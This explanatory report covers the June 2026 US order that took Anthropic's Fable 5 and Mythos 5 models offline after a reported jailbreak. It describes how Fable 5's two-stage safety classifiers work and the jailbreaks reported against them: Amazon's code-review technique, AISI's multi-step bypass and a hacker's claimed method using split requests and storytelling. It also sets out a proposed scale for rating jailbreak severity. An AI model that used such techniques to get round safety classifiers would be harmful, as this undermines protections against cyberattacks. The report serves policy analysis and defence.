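# The US government's June 2026 block and partial release of Anthropic's Mythos model

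## The models, the agencies and the order of events

On 26 June 2026 the US Commerce Department allowed Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, to give its most capable model, Claude Mythos 5, to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Two weeks earlier, the department had placed export controls on Mythos 5 and a sister model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had responded by switching both off for all customers worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the permission in a letter to Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported it that evening. Fable 5, which had been available to the public for only three days before the shutdown, remained unavailable.

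The permission was news partly because it eased what Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, called the US government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations. Anthropic was also valued at more than $900 billion and had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The way Lutnick eased the June order was new too, because he approved the users of a commercial product by name, in an annex to his letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On the same Friday OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners. Four days later the Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on Anthropic's models.

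### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, AI systems that answer questions, write computer code and carry out long tasks for users. On 7 April 2026 the company announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it withheld the model because AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a mistake in code that lets an outsider crash a program, steal data or take over a machine, and an exploit is a working method of doing so.

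Project Glasswing was the company's way of putting the model to use anyway. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to search their own code and repair it before attackers had comparable tools, and Anthropic put up as much as $100 million in free usage. On 2 June, in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. So the programme had just gone international when the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from the newest model. (In October 2026 Anthropic began to move Glasswing's members into a broader scheme, the Cyber Verification Program.)

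On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it described in the accompanying system card as two configurations of one new model (Anthropic, 2026). It released Fable 5 to everyone, with strong safeguards. When a user asked about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seemed to be collecting Fable 5's answers to train a rival model, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5 lacked the cyber safeguards and went to the Glasswing partners as an upgrade to Mythos Preview.

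| Model | Launch | Who could use it | Relation to the others | Price per million tokens (word fragments), in and out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Glasswing organisations: about 50 at first, about 200 by June | First of the Mythos models | $25 and $125 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Glasswing organisations | Successor to Mythos Preview, without the cyber safeguards | $10 and $50 |
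| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The general public | Same underlying model as Mythos 5, with strong safeguards | $10 and $50 |

Public users of Fable 5 were, in effect, getting Mythos 5 unless they triggered the safeguards. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered them. Some press accounts call Fable 5 a weaker version of Mythos, which is true only when the safeguards are triggered.

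### What testers measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published some of the first outside test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Testers gave the model "capture the flag" exercises, in which it had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated corporate network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

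AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did even better, finishing the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed a simulation built around industrial systems, which no earlier model had completed. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

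The research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) on 11 June, the day before the order. It pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, was two to three months ahead of the trend. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. On one benchmark of complete attack tasks, it scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

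Most of those benchmarks test how well models write exploits. The evidence on how well they find vulnerabilities is less clear. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's progress update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 serious findings from open-source software and judged about 91% of the sample to be real, though only 62% proved as severe as the model had estimated. But the partners were also spending far more on the search than before, and Epoch AI could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of the model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, got five reports from Mythos Preview, of which one was a low-severity flaw and four were false alarms.

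An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they did not meet the standard Mythos had set (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Epoch AI's figures give that view some support on exploits but much less on finding flaws, which smaller and older models already did well.

None of these results describes the public version of Fable 5, which was protected mainly by safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on the company's cyber test tasks with the classifiers running, but nobody in those tests was trying to get round them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one behaviour, while a universal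 jailbreak unlocks a whole class. Anyone with a universal jailbreak for cyber tasks would have had something close to Mythos 5 for the price of a Fable subscription, which helps to explain why officials moved so fast when Amazon reported that its researchers had jailbroken the model.

### What the order of 12 June barred

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people. They can also apply inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) define a "deemed export" as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's own country.

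The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a specially protected individual. Boston College's *Key Definitions* includes refugees among protected individuals. The term "foreign person" also covers organisations not incorporated under US law. Newspapers usually write "foreign national" instead, which wrongly suggests that the rules apply to green card holders.

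Lutnick imposed the controls through an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person worldwide, even one on its own staff. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

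The letter barred foreign persons, but not Americans, from using Fable 5. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because the order took effect at once and, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It saw no other way to be sure of cutting off every foreign person.

The shorthand may still be fair to what the government wanted. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telephoned Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would in effect force the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The account comes from a single anonymous US official, but it fits with the rest of that Friday, which officials had spent trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

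American companies needed Lutnick's permission on 26 June to get Mythos 5 back because so many of them employ foreign persons. His second letter removed the licence requirement for the listed organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff.

### The people and the agencies

Lutnick signed both letters, and two parts of his department did much of the work behind them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and already had an arrangement with Anthropic to test its models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and codebreaking agency, joined CAISI in judging Anthropic's repairs. The US official told Axios that the two agencies found the company's first changes inadequate and sent it back to make more.

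Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but he was the first official to hear of the jailbreak from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon. Amazon is Anthropic's investor and business partner, and was also the source of the complaint against it. Bessent had been worried about Mythos and the banks since the spring, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns. The two met Amodei on 17 April, while Anthropic was in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the meeting as a sign of improving relations.

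National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who advises the president on cybersecurity, took part in the technical talks in June. He and Bessent did not get on. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

David Sacks, a Silicon Valley figure who had shaped the administration's AI policy, was the best-known opponent of any licensing of AI models. Earlier in the year he had moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside panel, so he no longer worked on AI policy day to day when Lutnick sent his letter. Axios' *Scoop* on the June order still called him the White House's chief AI adviser and credited him with keeping the president's recent executive order on AI voluntary.

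The main figures on Anthropic's side were Amodei, to whom Lutnick addressed the first letter, and Brown, the co-founder and chief compute officer, to whom he addressed the second. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei took a hands-off role and that this reduced friction, but a source told Axios that Amodei never stepped back. In both accounts, Brown met senior officials, and Axios's source said he could go through the models' behaviour line by line with the government's specialists.

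### Dates

- **2 June 2026.** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which tells agencies to design a voluntary review of powerful models before release. Anthropic expands Project Glasswing the same day.
- **9 June.** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
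- **11 June.** Amazon calls administration officials in the evening about its jailbreak report. At least five other companies also call, that evening or the next morning.
- **12 June.** Lutnick's letter reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, by the company's account in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By about 10 pm users have lost Fable 5.
- **26 June.** Lutnick lets Mythos 5 go to the trusted partners on his list. Fable 5 stays off.
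- **30 June.** The Commerce Department withdraws the controls on both models.
- **1 July.** Fable 5 returns to users worldwide. Anthropic is still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners, at home and abroad.

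## The reported jailbreak of Fable 5 and how serious it was

Lutnick's order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic had deliberately set those safeguards to block a good deal of harmless work, so getting past them was not necessarily dangerous. The seriousness of the finding depends on whether the work Fable 5 did for the researchers was harmful, and on whether they could have got the same help from another model.

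### How the safeguards work

Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, but a determined user can sometimes persuade them to comply. Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers that training produces) as Mythos 5, so the two products differ mainly in the protections Anthropic put around the model. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these protections.

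The most important of them are the safety classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage process. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything suspicious. A separate language model then reviews the flagged conversation, along with the probe's output, and decides whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's products, the user sees a notice when Opus 4.8 takes over a blocked request.

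Fable 5's classifiers can take many turns to block an attempt to write an exploit. Anthropic ran 410 tests in which the model tried to write exploits for the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of them, after 27 turns on average.

No classifier can separate good requests from bad ones perfectly, so Anthropic added what it calls a safety margin. The classifiers block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would annoy users, and many complained.

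After Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic published the four categories it wants the classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders can use the work.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants Fable 5 to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit such work to trustworthy users |
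| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Searching for software flaws can fall under either kind of dual use, depending on how hard the flaws are to find. Anthropic reasons that defenders need to find flaws to fix them, and that they gain little if Fable 5 refuses to look for flaws that half a dozen other models would spot.

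Anthropic also keeps business customers' data for 30 days so that it can search past traffic for signs of misuse. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the rule covers Mythos 5, Fable 5 and any future model at least as capable, and Anthropic will not train new models on the data. Some businesses want AI suppliers to keep no data, and Anthropic acknowledged that the rule had done it some harm with customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic introduced enterprise safeguards that it says can give protection equivalent to keeping no data while still letting it police misuse.

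### How the safeguards held up before the launch

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach, and ranks minor ones below narrow and universal ones. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests inside the safety margin, and those requests were probably harmless anyway. On 30 June Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor, and said nobody had discovered a universal one.

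Most of the testing before the launch supports the company. In a public competition run with the security firm Gray Swan, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one task. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they could not automate their attacks on a large scale. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreak.

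Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests, and used it to try to get models to help with short hacking tasks. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their ordinary safeguards.

Testers at AISI, the British testing institute, got further. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After roughly two more days they could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of an attack in a row, but could not reliably get it to finish a long task. They were still working on this when Anthropic launched the model.

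A method that unlocks several areas of hacking is hard to call narrow. Anthropic's claim that nobody had a universal jailbreak is correct only if such a jailbreak must get the model to carry out long tasks as well as answer questions. Even so, AISI's result does not make Fable 5 look weaker than its competitors. In April, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. AISI warned against comparing the two models by the time it had spent on Fable 5.

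Separately from Amazon's report, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### What Amazon's researchers found, and who saw the evidence

Amazon had ordinary reasons to test Fable 5, since it runs Anthropic's models for its own cloud customers. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who organised an open letter against the order, made this point to Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. He thought Amazon had done nothing wrong in conducting the research.

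According to Anthropic's account of 30 June, the researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention exploit code.

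Anthropic may not have had all the relevant information that night. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. The company had watched a demonstration of the technique and read a report, but it was partly guessing that this report was the one behind the order. It seems to have reworded its statement on this point. The software developer Simon Willison copied parts of the statement at the time in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), and in his copy the company has reviewed "the report". The version on Anthropic's website has "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". Over the next two weeks, Anthropic went through the report and the evidence with Amazon and the government.

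A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that somebody had to deal with the problem, so officials later had more than Amazon's account to rely on. The official gave no results.

People outside the dispute had less information. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, CNAS still described the severity of the flaw as contested. It cited Anthropic's description of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and the administration's description of the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". The source's credibility is a reason to take the report seriously, but it doesn't show how bad the flaw was. The number of jailbreaks was also unclear. CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model, while Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

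### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence is a retest in which it gave the same problems to less capable models. It found that many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the single exploit produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. They were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, along with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so if Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit, doing so did not require anything special to Mythos.

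This is strong evidence if it is right, but it comes from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic's account of the retest leaves out the prompts, the number of attempts and the names of the flaws, so outsiders cannot repeat the test from it. A model may also find a flaw more easily when the tester already knows which code contains one, and Anthropic did not explain how it allowed for that.

Stamos agreed, telling Hendrix that he had seen no evidence of Amazon getting Fable 5 to do anything that Opus, GPT-5.5 or Chinese models could not. In his view, Mythos stands out because a user can give it the whole of a huge program, such as Firefox or the core of the Linux operating system, let it search for hours and then ask for a full exploit chain, a series of exploits that together make a working attack. He said that one security company, Palo Alto Networks, had spent about a million dollars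 running Mythos over its own code. He also said that Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do anything like this kind of search.

He is well informed but has taken a side, and he works for an AI security start-up, Corridor. He also overstated how readily other models would do such work, saying that GPT-5.5 would do it without refusing and that Opus 4.8 would "just do it no problem". Opus 4.8 has cyber safeguards that stopped Anthropic's automated attacker on 43% of its tasks, and GPT-5.5 must refuse some requests, since AISI needed a jailbreak for it.

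Katie Moussouris runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security and built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws. She told the Wall Street Journal that the kind of information Amazon obtained is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Frazier (2026) in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. Many security professionals also think finding flaws mainly helps defenders, because the owners of a program cannot fix a flaw they don't know about.

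Her argument works less well for the exploit code. Anthropic's own categories class exploit writing as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 should block, but the company described everything Amazon obtained as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Defenders do write small exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and Stamos thinks the government should worry only about full exploit chains. That may be the sensible threshold, but Anthropic's categories are stricter.

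Officials seem to have been more worried about the model than about the particular flaws. Frazier reports that David Sacks wrote on X that the decision was based on advanced cyber capabilities. The official who told Axios in June that other models did not meet the standard set by Mythos was making a similar argument. On this view, it hardly matters that Haiku could have found the same flaws, because somebody had got past the classifiers to the model behind them, Mythos 5.

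The retest cannot fully resolve this worry, because it covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, not what a more persistent attacker might have got with the same technique. But there is little sign that the technique could have gone much further. Anthropic says it exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and Amazon apparently never claimed otherwise. Judging by the public evidence, the finding was minor, though Anthropic played down one part of it, the exploit code. Officials may have had better evidence, but they have described their tests only in general terms.

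### The new classifier

Anthropic considered the flaw minor but fixed it. It worked with the government to train a new classifier to catch the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, Fable 5 may still provide some information, but Anthropic says it is too little to help an attacker. The company gave no figure for variations on the technique.

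The new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. When this happens, the programmer gets a weaker assistant, because Fable 5 hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It is also unclear whether the repair made anyone much safer, since Opus 4.8 found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit in Anthropic's own retest. If the retest is right, an attacker blocked by the new classifier may well get the same help from Opus 4.8.

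CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Both accounts can be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still fail against one known technique. But the company and the official each reported the part of the verdict that suited them. The NSA's demand for further fixes implies that it accepted there was something to fix, though the official did not say what, if anything, the agency had confirmed about Amazon's finding.

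Anthropic has since relaxed the rule at the centre of the case. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets any user search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the model still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because people without the source code are more likely to be attackers. Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Anthropic's Opus 5 does.

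So Fable 5.1 will do on request at least some of what Amazon's researchers had to trick Fable 5 into doing. The change also affects what counts as a jailbreak. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, reported 11 possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, and Anthropic dismissed one because the model had only found and patched a flaw, which the new policy allows.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the problem in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published a fuller draft after Fable 5 became available again. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

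The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. For example, the discovery of a novel and critical flaw in widely used software could justify a higher level even if the technique that produced it was unreliable.

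Anthropic's draft does not include a rating for the Amazon finding, but the public facts are enough for a rough one.

| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | Zero if the retest is right, since weaker public models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | Low. It worked on several flaws, which rules out a zero, but by Anthropic's account it unlocked only one kind of behaviour |
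| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack | Uncertain, probably low. Only one flaw came with exploit code, but Anthropic has not said how many attempts the researchers needed |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Zero if Amazon kept it confidential, higher if other companies had found it too |

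The Amazon finding scores zero for capability gain, which under the draft rules makes it CJS-0 whatever its other scores. An official who thought the technique could have unlocked more of Mythos would score capability gain higher and might reach a very different level. The scale would therefore have narrowed the June dispute to whether to believe the retest, but would not have settled it.

The rating also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

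The rule that counts for most also clears Anthropic in the Amazon case, which is convenient for the company. But CNAS had proposed a four-part test for the government four days before Anthropic's announcement, and that test also treats a jailbreak as less severe when it unlocks only capabilities that are already available. It also considers whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out alone, a distinction that would have been useful for describing AISI's results. Under the CNAS proposal, CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. In June the only such comparison with published results was Anthropic's own.

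Anthropic opened a programme to collect new jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a service through which researchers report security flaws to companies. It also said it was forming a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), the programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other AI companies as well, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

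Both have reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and they found these terms much better than usual. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons is far more secretive, and they suspect the company was more open about cyber jailbreaks because the government had just forced its model offline. They support the severity scale and have urged other developers to work on it. They also object to companies grading jailbreaks of their own models, because each company has an obvious reason to play down a serious one.

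In September, Anthropic was still grading the jailbreaks of its own models. It used the four criteria in the system card for Fable 5.1 and reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. This is a weaker assurance than its June statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, so a universal jailbreak known only to a few expert testers might not count as critical.

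## How the warning became a government order on 12 June

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic roughly a day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about the jailbreak. The administration and the company broadly agree on who called whom in between, but they disagree about what officials asked Anthropic to do, how long they gave it, what evidence they showed it, and whether they had already decided on export controls. Few people have described that day under their own names. Sacks posted his version on X the next morning, Anthropic published its statement, and President Trump and a Commerce Department official answered questions later. Most other details come from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to Anthropic or Amazon.

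### Jassy's call on 11 June

The warning reached Bessent, the Treasury secretary, partly by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to two people familiar with Amazon. Jassy had a previously scheduled call with White House officials that Thursday about something else. He brought up what his researchers had found, and the officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and described the Fable 5 jailbreak. The order that followed applied only to Anthropic, but Jassy had also stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

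Herrera and Nolan also report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so the company probably knew of it before any official called.

A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Both versions could be true if officials had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model and Jassy gave it during a call about something else. But Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos, found it unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 at the White House's request or on its own initiative. Amazon said publicly only that it was "not uncommon" for governments to seek its advice on security risks, which suggests a request but doesn't confirm one.

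Jassy was one of several tech leaders who raised concerns that week, according to a source in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Axios counted at least five other companies. Neither report names them or describes what they had found, so it is unclear whether they had jailbroken Fable 5 themselves or had only heard about Amazon's result.

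There is no good evidence for the claim in some accounts that a post on X set off the order. *The Day the US Government Shut Down the Most Powerful AI* attributes the order to a post by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who announced within hours of the launch, around 10 June, that he had "liberated" Fable 5. Anthropic dismissed this as no real jailbreak, and it doesn't match what prompted the government to act. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that Pliny used several AI agents, swapped characters, storytelling and requests broken into small pieces to get material on hacking and chemistry. Officials described a much plainer technique to Anthropic, which was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Sacks also wrote that the warning came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic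 and the government, which fits Amazon but not Pliny. The post may still have added to officials' worries.

### The Friday calls

Politico has the fullest account of Friday 12 June, based mainly on two administration officials and a senior White House official, all unnamed. Senior officials met that morning to discuss the model. Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Cairncross, the national cyber director, attended, and Bessent joined remotely on his way to an event in Houston. After the meeting they tried to reach Amodei.

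Accounts of this step also conflict. Two of the officials told Politico that Amodei was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and he was on the phone within 75 minutes. Anthropic offered them other senior leaders in the meantime.

Amodei then had three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, and several White House staff joined some of the calls. Amodei assumed that the officials had misunderstood the finding. He defended the safeguards and argued that a bypass for one specific task was much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all of Anthropic's protections.

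He did not persuade them. A White House official said they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". They urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government to fix it. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to the senior White House official.

A US official told Axios that Lutnick called Amodei at Trump's direction, said that Anthropic had to resolve the problem fast, and warned him that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee in July that the Commerce Department had not put the letter through an interagency review and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the Commerce Department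 can send an is-informed letter without their formal agreement, which helps explain how it could act within hours.

### Why everyone lost access

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter.

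Anthropic could probably have met the first half of that requirement by blocking users outside the United States. It already prohibited access from China. The second half was much harder because a user's location does not show their citizenship. A French engineer living in Seattle counts as a foreign person, but to Anthropic she would look like any other customer there. The company had no system for making users prove their nationality, and it could not realistically have applied for individual licences for a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

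The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs, so even a version restricted to verified Americans would have locked out part of its staff.

Mythos 5 might have been easier to keep running, since only vetted organisations had access and they could perhaps have screened their own employees. But the letter left no time to arrange this, and Anthropic removed both models for everyone. Simon Willison recorded Fable 5's shutdown with a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. His last successful request was just before 9:58 pm Eastern time, and the next, at 9:59, failed.

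Whether Anthropic or the government made the shutdown global depends on how one reads the letter. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. The Harvard Law Review described the government as effectively withdrawing a technology worldwide. If Lutnick did tell Amodei that night that the goal was to take the models offline, the Harvard Law Review's description is more accurate, and the letter's wording about foreign persons was mainly a means to that goal.

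### Where the two accounts conflict

The table gives each side's version of the four main points in dispute.

| Disputed point | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials ask Anthropic to act, and did it refuse? | Sacks, on the record: they asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused (Nolan). Unnamed officials: they urged him to withdraw it, and he made no commitment (Politico) | Unnamed person: officials never asked Anthropic to work with them and only declared a deadline (Politico) |
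| How long did Anthropic have? | Unnamed official: the two sides talked for hours, starting early on Friday (Axios) | Unnamed source: 90 minutes, starting with a call at 1 pm (Axios) |
| What evidence did it see? | Unnamed official: the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof" (Politico) | On the record: officials gave only verbal evidence, and the letter contained no details (Anthropic) |
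| Was the order a last resort? | Unnamed official: yes, after hours of "begging" (Politico) | Unnamed person: there was no begging (Politico) |

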